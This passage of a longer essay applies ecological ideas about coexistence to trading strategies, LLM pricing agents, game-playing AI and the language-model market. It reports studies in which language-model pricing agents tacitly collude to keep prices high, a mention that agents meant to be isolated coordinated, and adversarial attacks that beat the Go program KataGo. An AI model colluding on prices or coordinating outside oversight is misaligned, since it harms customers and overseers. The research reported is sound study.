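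The relations between strategies change when wealth is distributed differently. With 55 per cent of the wealth in value investing, more trend following lowered value investors' returns, while more value investing raised trend followers' returns, as with predators and prey. From some starting points with most of the wealth in noise trading, at least one strategy eventually disappeared, so the advantage of rarity did not always protect every strategy.

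Even the pull towards balance was weak. At the balance, all three strategies earn 2.05 per cent a year, almost the same as an investor gets by simply holding the stock, so luck swamps the differences between them. Investors often compare strategies by their return per unit of risk, the *Sharpe ratio*. If one strategy's ratio is higher by $\Delta S$, the number of years needed to detect this with a confidence of $s$ standard deviations is about

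$$\tau = \left(\frac{s}{\Delta S}\right)^2.$$

It would take 400 years of returns to show, at two standard deviations, that a strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than that of the American stock index, which would make it a fifth better. After 200 simulated years, the strategies' shares of wealth were often more than 20 per cent away from balance. Changing how fast investors moved their money made little difference. Prices swung most when value investors had just lost a lot of wealth and trend followers still had plenty of it.

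In the *minority game*, which the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, an odd number of players, say 101, repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. At most 50 can win a round, and if everyone follows the same rule, everyone loses. Each player has a few rules that predict the next winning side from recent rounds, and uses whichever has done best so far. If the rules look back only a round or two, few rules are possible, so many players use the same one and switch sides together. Fewer players then win, on average, than if everyone had tossed a coin.

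### The losses of August 2007

Something similar seems to have happened to *quantitative* hedge funds, which choose stocks by computer. Many of them balance their purchases with short sales, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how some of the most consistently profitable of these funds reported month-to-date losses of 5 to 30 per cent after the week of 6 August. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on the 7th and 8th, when the heavy losses began.

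Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they tested a simple strategy of the same kind. Every day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. Before trading costs, it made 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 but only 0.13 per cent in 2007. They attribute the decline to growing competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing. To match in 2007 what it earned in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital, the test strategy would have needed positions worth nine times its capital.

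With positions worth twice its capital, the strategy lost 6.85 per cent over 7, 8 and 9 August. With positions worth nine times its capital, it would have lost about 31 per cent. On 10 August it gained 5.92 per cent and ended the week almost where it had started, but funds that had sold in the meantime missed part of the recovery.

They tentatively suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to sell a portfolio quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgages. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions. Their simulations suggested that there were two waves of selling, on 1 and 6 August, and that the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew from 8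 August.

Crowding had lowered returns for years, but borrowing hid the decline from the funds' investors, and money kept coming in. The correction in August 2007 took only days, and the funds whose positions most resembled those being sold lost the most. An investor with cash and no similar positions could have profited by buying on the 9th and holding through the 10th, but a fund that had to sell on the 9th missed the recovery.

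### Whether language-model traders behave alike

Funds that rely on language models could end up making the same trades without copying each other, if their models respond to news in the same way. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls this strategy homogenisation and describes it as a plausible risk. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market descriptions that varied in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared the remainders. Pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks had more similar remainders. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

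Similar remainders matter because they do not average out. If $N$ traders' remainders each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the second term, so eight models would reduce the total to about 0.011 and a thousand would barely reduce it further. But the seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, which is weak evidence for a trend.

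Behaving alike can also be useful. In simulated markets where models from one family traded alongside noise traders, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share of trading grew. The result reversed when every model was told that the value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and instructed to trade on the lower figure. With only language models trading, the average pricing error then rose to five to seven times the baseline. This rise partly reflects the models following instructions. Each market also contained only one model family, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have produced smaller errors.

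Mixtures of model families might well behave differently, since *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found large differences between families in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers propose prices. Prices in those auctions settled at the competitive level less reliably than in markets of human traders.

### Language models that set prices

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested mixtures directly in a market where four firms sell similar products and each lets a language model set its price. Each product costs 1 to make. If the firms compete, the price settles at 1.33, while a price of 2.05 would maximise their joint profit.

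When all four firms charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If only one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. By the same demand equation, each earns 0.12 if all four charge 1.50. Undercutting is therefore most profitable when it is rare, but it is more profitable than keeping the high price however many rivals undercut. It would replace high prices entirely unless firms feared that rivals would respond.

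Lee tested small models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 11 combinations, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The agents could not communicate, and Lee instructed them to maximise long-run profit. Four copies of Anthropic's model earned 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. Four of Google's earned 72 per cent, and four of DeepSeek's earned 24 per cent. Four of OpenAI's earned none of it, because their prices drifted above the most profitable level.

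Mixing models did not by itself lower prices. Mixed markets that included Google's model, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Anthropic's were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, DeepSeek's model earned the most, followed by Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's. This is a ranking, not a cycle, so a model at the bottom would not recover by beating the one at the top. Lee did not test markets in which one firm's model differs from the other three, so the results can't show whether any model gains from being rare.

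Other differences between agents matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent has more reason to undercut now. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the information a firm gives its agent can decide the outcome. Agents that saw every recent price, including their rivals', kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received only periodic summaries of their own results drove prices close to the competitive level. Against four standard pricing algorithms, the agents with summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the joint profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting. The language models' advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that also learned from rivals' prices.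 Two firms that use the same model can therefore follow different strategies if they give it different information.

### Many strategies under one owner

An advantage to rare strategies, like a strong trade-off, can keep many strategies in use without keeping many owners in business. When a fund has put as much money into one strategy as that strategy can absorb, it can start another, so crowding limits the strategy more than it limits the fund. Scholl and colleagues treat each strategy as though a single fund used it. Their results would be the same whether one firm or three ran the strategies, as long as each strategy's profits stayed in that strategy.

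A shock can also spread from one strategy to another when the same firm runs both. Khandani and Lo suspect that the selling in August 2007 began in a firm with several strategies, which sold stocks because of losses elsewhere. Their test strategy hardly suffered in August 1998, when funds that traded bonds were in crisis. They suggest this was partly because fewer firms then ran both kinds of strategy.

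Conversely, many owners can run nearly the same strategy, as the funds did in 2007. And if ten independent firms rent the same language model, a single update from its developer can change how all ten trade.

A trading firm has a reason to avoid the model its rivals use, since prices already reflect a forecast that everybody has. This could help a small developer sell to traders, though a company that uses a model to answer customers' emails loses little if its rivals use the same one. A large developer could also meet the traders' demand itself by training several models that trade differently.

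## Game-playing AI agents and the diversity of their strategies

Researchers can test more cleanly in games than in markets whether competition among AI agents leaves several strategies in use or one best player. Each match has a clear result, and they can repeat it thousands of times with the same two agents.

### AlphaStar's league

Many game-playing systems learn by *self-play*, in which an agent plays against its own latest version and training reinforces whatever wins. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that this works only if an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

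Training an agent only against its latest version can fail in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies. An early attack tends to beat an opponent who spends everything on growth. Heavy early defences tend to beat the early attack, and a player who spends on growth eventually outproduces one who spent on defences. The agent can learn these strategies one after another, forget each in turn and end up where it started.

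Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained its StarCraft system, AlphaStar, in a league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three groups of agents. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent. The main agents trained against themselves and all the frozen players. *Main exploiters* trained only against the main agents, so they learned to attack those agents' weaknesses even if they played badly against everyone else. *League exploiters* trained against all the frozen players and looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. After an exploiter added a copy of itself, DeepMind could reset the exploiter to its starting point, from which it might find a different weakness.

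According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The variety of players in its training league helped produce this result, but competition did not maintain that variety. Frozen players stayed in the league however often they lost, as if Lenski's team had thawed ancestral *E. coli* and added them to the flask every day.

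### A skill part and a cyclic part

Balduzzi and colleagues showed that any two-player game of this kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, splits into a part that depends on skill and a part that runs in circles. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the probability that agent $v$ beats agent $w$, minus one half. Give each agent a rating $f$ equal to its average $\phi$ against the whole population, including itself. Then

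$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w).$$

The remainder $c$, the cyclic part, averages to zero for every agent, so an extra advantage against some opponents always comes with a disadvantage against others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to preferences in language-model training, proves that only one such split exists.

Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of games, B beats C in 70 per cent, and C beats A in 60 per cent. The ratings are 0.033 for A, 0 for B and −0.033 for C. On ratings alone, A should beat C in 57 per cent of games, but the cyclic part lowers this to 40 per cent.

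Now suppose A beats C in 60 per cent of games and nothing else changes. A beats both of the others, so the wins no longer form a circle. The ratings become 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which predict that A beats C in 70 per cent of games. The remainder still runs in a circle, with a strength of 0.1 at each step. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that in many real games the better player wins but differences in rating do not add up. A cyclic part therefore does not show that any weaker agent beats a stronger one.

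Even if three agents really do beat one another in a circle, all three may not survive. If agents multiply in proportion to their results in a game where one side's gain equals the other's loss, the swings in their numbers neither shrink nor widen, which is the boundary case $\alpha + \beta = 2$ in the section on *E. coli*. In a finite population, chance would eventually eliminate two of them.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested how training can add variety. They used a game called Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the player with more coins in an area wins it. A division of 5, 4 and 1 beats 4, 3 and 3, which beats 6, 2 and 2, which beats 5, 4 and 1. The method that worked best was to train each leading agent against opponents it already beat or tied with. Training agents against opponents they lose to makes them more alike, as when rock learns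 to beat paper and becomes more like scissors. AI developers may converge in the same way if they respond to every lost customer by copying the rival's product.

### Fewer styles at the top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that games people enjoy have the most cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) at intermediate skill levels. Beginners lose to almost everyone, and experts mostly know how to answer every style, but intermediate players' results depend a lot on their opponent.

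To measure this, the researchers took a large group of agents and found the *Nash equilibrium*, here a mixture of agents that no agent in the group beats on average. The agents in this mixture formed the first cluster. The researchers removed them, found the equilibrium of the remaining agents, and repeated this until none were left. A cluster's position in the sequence measures its skill, and its size shows how many different styles matter at that level. An agent that beats all the others forms a cluster of one, while rock, paper and scissors form a cluster of three.

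They applied the method to nine games. Eight were small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and for each they built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used the 900 agents in AlphaStar's final league. In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle and the smallest were at the two ends.

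They also simulated learning in a population that started with the weakest agents. At each step, the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the population's oldest member. Small populations got stuck cycling among strategies. Populations above a critical size usually reached the strongest agents, because they contained enough styles that a newcomer could not win by exploiting just one. Variety in training therefore helped produce a single best type of player.

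The way the researchers built the agents may explain part of the narrowing. Many of the agents searched a fixed number of moves ahead and moved at random if the search did not reach the end of the game. A deeper search made an agent stronger and left less to chance, so the strongest agents had fewer ways to differ. Czarnecki and colleagues also acknowledge that the shape of the AlphaStar data may reflect the training more than StarCraft itself, because DeepMind had trained later agents to beat earlier ones.

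The pattern also depends on the game. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing towards the top, because a strong player must switch unpredictably between many equally good ways to divide its forces. AI developers that divide a limited budget among several markets may resemble Blotto players more than Go players. But a single developer could use all the good divisions in turn, so this variety does not require many developers.

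### An enemy trained against KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers changed KataGo's rules for passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games, so they trained another. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring. The new adversary's training used only 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's, but it won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo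 that examined 4,096 positions per move and 72 per cent against a version that examined ten million.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that cycles shrink at high skill. With only these three players, the clustering method would put all of them in the first cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues found few styles at the top partly because their board-game samples contained no agent trained to beat the strongest ones.

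KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The adversary's win rate fell almost to zero, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against a network from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences and defeated them all:

- KataGo's developer continued to add such positions to its training. A new adversary won 56 per cent of games against a network from May 2024, even when that network examined 65,536 positions per move.
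- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. At the end, a separate adversary won 81 per cent of games against a version that examined 512 positions per move, after using less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender.
- They trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. It also lost to attacks that used rings of stones.

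The last result suggests that the type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent identical to the learner gives it little reason to explore unusual positions.

The adversary resembles a virus that specialises in a common bacterium. Over the nine rounds, later adversaries usually beat earlier versions of KataGo, and later versions of KataGo beat earlier adversaries. Like the arms race between bacteria and viruses that accumulate improvements, this one gives no advantage to older or rarer types. A virus also kills cells, whereas the adversary only makes KataGo lose a game. An attack would limit a dominant AI system only if the developer lost users or money as a result.

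Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness, although the adversary could exploit it reliably only in KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the trick and won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the trick against several other leading programs.

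### The security case against a single system

Security specialists often warn against having everyone run the same software, because a single flaw can then affect everyone. Suppose each of ten systems has a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year, and the flaws are independent. The expected share of users affected is 5 per cent whether everyone uses one system or the users are spread evenly over all ten. But the chance that every user is affected in the same year falls from 5 per cent with one system to about one in ten trillion with ten.

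Attackers also have a reason to prefer the most popular system. If an attack costs a million dollars to develop and earns 10 dollars per user, it is profitable only against systems with more than 100,000 users. Smaller systems are then safe, which gives the rare type an advantage. But if AI lowers the cost to 10,000 dollars, any system with more than 1,000 users becomes worth attacking.

The Go programs show that systems with different names can share the same flaws. Systems that learn from similar data by similar methods may fail together, in which case ten developers give little more protection than one. A popular system also receives more scrutiny and has more money for repairs, which could make it safer than its rivals. But flaws can survive scrutiny. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did.

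### Language models that write fighting programs

In the 1984 programming game Core War, programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors. The model evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written warriors, 96 per cent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, while a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 28 per cent of them.

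The researchers then made each new warrior fight all the previous champions of its own run at once. They did 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied more of these opponents, and champions from different runs got more similar scores against them, though their code stayed as varied. The trend towards similar behaviour was weak and visible only across many runs.

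The experiment's design partly explains this. A warrior that has to face every past champion at once needs to be a generalist. Raising the number of past champions each new warrior faced from one to as many as ten also cut the number of rock-paper-scissors trios among them by 77 per cent. The measure of behaviour matters too, because two warriors that beat almost every opponent get similar scores even if they fight in different ways. Each run kept only one line of champions, so the experiment could not show whether two lines would persist together.

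The search within each round did preserve variety. The researchers sorted warriors by how much memory they touched and how many processes they started, and kept the best warrior of each kind. When they kept only the best warrior overall, the search produced worse champions. As in AlphaStar's league, the designers maintained variety because it helped them find strong players.

The result is relevant to AI developers that face the same customers and rivals. Their products could come to behave alike even if each company builds its own. The products would then overlap more, so their survival would depend more on small differences in quality.

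### Learners that divide up the work

Li (2026) reports the opposite tendency in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*. Eight learners made forecasts from real data on six subjects, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and New York taxi trips. In each of 500 rounds, the environment was in one of four or six conditions, such as a rising or falling market, and each learner picked one of five forecasting methods. Only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs about the methods and shifted its preference towards the current condition.

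Li measured specialisation by

$$S = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln R}, \qquad H = -\sum_r a_r \ln a_r,$$

where $R$ is the number of conditions and $a_r$ is the share of a learner's preference that goes to condition $r$. A learner with no preference scores 0, and one that cares about a single condition scores 1. With four conditions, a learner that puts 70 per cent of its preference on one and 10 per cent on each of the others scores 0.32.

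The learners' specialisation scores averaged 0.329, compared with 0.127 for learners that chose methods at random. A bonus of up to 30 per cent for success in a learner's favourite condition raised the average to 0.747, the headline result, so more than half of that specialisation depended on the bonus. Li concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists, but even without the bonus, much of the specialisation was due to the rules Li set. Li chose the conditions and methods so that different methods suited different conditions, and rewarded only one winner per round. Li expects specialisation to weaken if several learners can win.

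The rules also made exclusion impossible, because a learner that never won stayed in the population without penalty, whereas a company that never wins customers runs out of money. $S$ measures individual learners, so it would be high even if all eight preferred the same condition.

Li also tries to prove that two identical learners cannot be in equilibrium if there are more learners than conditions. But when a learner moves to a new condition, the proof mistakenly subtracts one from the number of learners already there instead of adding one. Suppose eight learners spread evenly over four equally valuable conditions. Each learner shares its condition with one other and gets half the reward. If it moved, it would share with two others and get a third of the reward. It therefore stays, and four pairs of identical learners persist.

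Specialisation helped the group, which forecast 26.5 per cent better on average than eight learners that all used the single best method. But Li did not test a group that used several methods without competing, so the gain may come from the variety of methods rather than from how the learners arrived at it.

### When a thousand agents are one competitor

Counting agents can greatly overstate the number of competitors. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that including a second copy of scissors in rock, paper and scissors adds nothing to the range of possible play. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents run one model and the other 100 are divided equally among ten other models. The effective number of competitors is 1,000 if each agent counts as a competitor, but only about 1.2 if each model does.

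Copies of a model do not automatically cooperate. In self-play, two copies of the same agent try to beat each other because training rewards each for winning. Copies that work for different companies may also compete for customers if instructed to. Whether copies act as one competitor depends on their goals and on whether they can recognise and contact each other. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported coordination among agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other.

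Having many copies helps when the copies work together. In Core War, the best warriors usually ran many processes at once, since an opponent must stop all of them to win. The processes all belong to one warrior, much as the nests of an Argentine ant supercolony belong to one population.

If copies cooperate only with each other, the most common model gains a further advantage. Suppose agents meet at random, and each earns 3 when it meets a copy of itself and 2 when it meets any other agent. If one model runs 90 per cent of the agents, they earn 2.9 on average, while the remaining 10 per cent, run by a rival, earn 2.1. Each model does better the more common it is, the same kind of feedback that helps *Gilbertiodendron* keep its patches of forest. The advantage would disappear if agents cooperated equally well with every model, because a rare model's agents would then earn as much as a common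 one's.

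## The market for language models, 2023 to 2026

Language model developers compete for the same customers with similar products, so we can check whether niche partitioning, which lets many wildflower species coexist on one soil, also works among AI developers. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) asked whether competition makes developers' models more alike. They built a mathematical model of the competition and looked for the same patterns in public ratings and usage data.

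### A contest over several skills

In their model, each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding, mathematics and science. Judges compare the resulting language models in pairs, and each developer tries to win as many comparisons as it can for its money. With $N$ developers, the payoff to developer $i$ is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}) - c(X_i).$$

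Here $\theta_{ik}$ is how good developer $i$ is at skill $k$, $w_k$ is the weight that judges give the skill, and $c(X_i)$ is the cost of the developer's total investment. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in skill into a chance of winning. A common choice is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives evenly matched developers a 50 per cent chance each and a developer with a lead of 0.69 a 67 per cent chance.

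The outcome depends on each developer's production function, the economists' term for how well it turns investment into skill. If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If their functions are nearly the same and that equilibrium is stable, they build nearly identical models.

Suppose two developers compete in coding and writing, which count equally. Investing $x$ in a skill raises it to $a\ln(1+x)$, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. If $a$ is 1 for both developers in both skills, each invests 1.25 in each skill and wins half of its comparisons. If $a$ falls to 1/4 for the first developer in writing and for the second in coding, then in equilibrium the first invests 1 in coding and nothing in writing, and the second does the opposite. Each wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its own skill and one-third in the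 other. The first developer stays specialized because a small investment in writing would return only half its cost. Both still win half of their comparisons overall, but each invests a total of 1 instead of 2.5.

Developers stop specialising once $a$ for the weaker skill rises above 1/2, so each has to be at least twice as productive in its stronger skill as in the other. This difference also has to persist when developers borrow staff and methods from each other.

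Developers that use different methods can still end up with similar products. In another of the paper's examples, each developer gets nearly all of its skill from a different kind of investment. But the judges give 65 per cent of the weight to the second skill, so both developers aim at it and end up with a nearly identical balance of skills.

The contest also may not settle. Suppose two developers compete on one skill, returns to investment do not diminish, and the judges notice small differences. If the developers are level, each gains by investing slightly more. If one is ahead, a rival that has stopped investing gains by investing twice as much as the leader. No fixed pair of investments is therefore an equilibrium, which may partly explain why developers overtake each other so often.

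In this model of competition, no developer drops out, however badly it does, so the model can explain when surviving developers will differ but not how many will survive.

### Shrinking gaps and some lasting strengths

Raman and colleagues took their ratings from LM Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of their comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The researchers used eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

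Each developer's relative strength in a category was calculated by taking its highest-rated model at each date and subtracting the developer's overall strength and the category's average difficulty. If a developer does 20 points better in coding than in general, and the average developer does 10 points better, the first developer's relative strength in coding is 10.

Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either a relative strength in every quarter or a relative weakness in every quarter. Anthropic's models were always relatively weak in the "English" category, and Cohere's were always relatively strong in creative writing. If strengths and weaknesses had varied randomly between quarters, almost none would have lasted this long, although the quarters are not fully independent because a developer's best model can stay the same for several of them. Google and Meta both did relatively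 well in creative writing and long conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic in following instructions.

The researchers also found that developers' profiles resembled each other about as little as randomly shuffled ones, and took this as a sign that developers had not all converged on one profile. But the calculation subtracts whatever all developers have in common, so identical profiles would leave only noise, which would look much like the shuffled data. The 29 lasting strengths and weaknesses are better evidence of real differences.

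The average size of these differences first rose and then fell, and the overall gaps between models shrank. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not shrink just because leading developers released more models. However, people who vote on everyday questions may find it harder to tell strong models apart, which would shrink the gaps in ratings even if the gaps in ability stayed the same.

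In the invasion test, smaller gaps in overall quality suggest smaller fitness differences, which favour coexistence, while less specialisation suggests more niche overlap, which hinders it. The ratings cannot show which change matters more.

The researchers then tested whether developers improve most where they lag, comparing each new flagship model from 12 developers with the one it replaced. For every 10 additional points by which the old model had trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by an extra 4.8 points, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. Noise in the ratings could produce a coefficient of only about 0.1.

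This may not mean that developers chase their rivals. When the researchers separated the developer's performance from the rival's, weakness in the developer's old model predicted improvement in that category, but strength in the rival's model did not. The comparison also adjusts for each developer's usual level in each category, so a flagship that is unusually poor at mathematics may just be followed by one that is as good at it as the developer's models normally are.

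Raman and colleagues say their data do not show that leaderboards cause any of these patterns. They add that rating differences may not matter to the people who use the models, and that real developers may care about their rank rather than their average win rate.

### How many developers share the market

If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the squares of their shares add up to $0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30$, so the effective number of competitors is 1/0.30, or 3.3. Regulators often use the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, which adds up the squared percentages and is 3,000 here. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number. If the largest developer bought the smallest, the effective number would fall to 2.6.

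Raman and colleagues measured usage with daily figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. The figures covered 408 models from January 2025 to September 2026. By August 2026, the effective number of developers had grown 2.7-fold and the effective number of models 2.4-fold. At least 70 per cent of the usage went to models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader.

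*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also finds that the market became less concentrated. Its concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to a rise in the effective number from 2.2 to 4.8. Prices fell steeply over roughly the same period, and the paper dates the start of a faster, competition-driven decline to May 2024.

OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its customers can switch models more easily than a company with a long contract. Some of its traffic goes through programs that choose a model automatically. It measures use in tokens, the pieces of words that models process, which gives cheap models a large weight. Suppose one developer sells 90 units at a dollar each and another sells 10 units at 10 dollars each. The effective number of developers is 1.2 by tokens but 2.0 by revenue.

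The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of large companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. It put their 2023 shares at 12, 50 and 7 per cent. The 2025 shares give an effective number of about 3.5, but all these estimates rest on a survey and the firm's own modelling.

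### Customers who use several models

Customers who use several suppliers weaken the advantage of size, as in web search. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once. Use of a new model usually grew quickly and settled within weeks. Some new models mainly took customers from existing ones, and others mainly attracted new use.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and reached a more cautious conclusion. The share of firms using several models had grown, but most firms still did most of their work with one. The researchers think firms were experimenting rather than settling on a permanent mixture. The leading models and developers changed often, and no model was the most popular for every use.

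Price could separate customers into niches. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's own traffic, describes companies paying high prices for important tasks while hobbyists and automated processes move to cheaper models. In its data, use appears to respond weakly to price. Demirer and colleagues estimated a somewhat stronger short-run response, with a 10 per cent price cut raising use by slightly more than 10 per cent.

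Buyers also care about things that price and test scores don't measure. The newsletter writer whoisnnamdi quotes the finding, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of equal intelligence but never reached 30 per cent of tokens. Trust, reliability or habit could explain this. Any of them might protect a developer from a cheaper rival, but only a preference that differs between customers would help a small developer regain lost market share.

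Habit can also favour whichever good model arrives first. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who chose among language models, asked them factual questions and came to prefer those that answered correctly. Six models competed in the first half of each simulation, and a seventh joined for the second half.

In one simulation, the most accurate model, Qwen3, joined late and took 36 per cent of the questions in the second half. In the other, Qwen3 was there from the start, DeepSeek V3.2 joined late, and Qwen3's second-half share was 58 per cent. The same seven models were competing in both cases, but the effective number was 4.1 when Qwen3 joined late and 2.6 when DeepSeek did. Both markets became more concentrated after the seventh model joined, so adding a model does not guarantee a more even market. The paper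 concludes that a latecomer struggles in a concentrated market, but DeepSeek got about 12 per cent whether it came early or late. With only ten users, chance could account for some of the difference in Qwen3's share.

### Whether a trade-off exists

Niche partitioning needs a trade-off, and it is unclear whether language models face one. In March 2023, the financial information company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on a mix of financial and general text. The idea was that a specialist would understand finance better than a general model. Within months, researchers found that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 did better on several of the same financial tasks, though not all.

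Specialised models have not disappeared. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) describes many in medicine, finance and mathematics, such as BioMedLM, which was trained on biomedical papers, and FinGPT, which is used for financial analysis. Many are small, which makes them cheap to run. But the survey covers what researchers have built, so it does not show whether these models keep their customers when general models improve.

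Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, provide a more direct test of how much general models specialise. They gave 26 models the same questions from eight kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and office work. They then predicted whether model $i$ would answer question $j$ correctly from only two numbers:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - d_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73 per cent chance on a question with a difficulty of 1, whatever the subject. This formula fitted well. When the researchers added eight further numbers for each model's particular strengths, the probability that the formula typically gave to the actual result rose only from about 76 to 79 per cent.

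They also tested six commercial routers, programs that choose a model for each question. If models specialised strongly, a good router should gain a lot by matching questions to models. None of the six did better than choosing at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. The test used single English questions from standard benchmarks, which may differ from what customers ask, and included no long tasks.

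Models can still differ greatly on particular tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 64.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol led on tests of long professional tasks, and across 14 benchmarks it averaged 97.6 per cent of the best score any model reached on each. A customer who could use every model would gain little over one who used only Sol, unless their work mostly resembled the tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

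The studies above don't show that improving one skill weakens another. Sol and Fable may differ because their developers chose different priorities, and either company might catch up without making its model worse at anything else. Some trade-off must exist when computing power is limited, because training on code uses computing time that could go to something else. Further training on one task can also make a model forget others. A direct test would hold the budget fixed, shift training from one skill to another and measure both. The studies compare finished models from companies with different budgets.

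If the trade-off is weak, a generalist displaces specialists, as in the two-resource calculation in the section on wildflowers. A single ability score fits well, which makes a weak trade-off more plausible, but it would also fit well if differences in budget hid a stronger trade-off.

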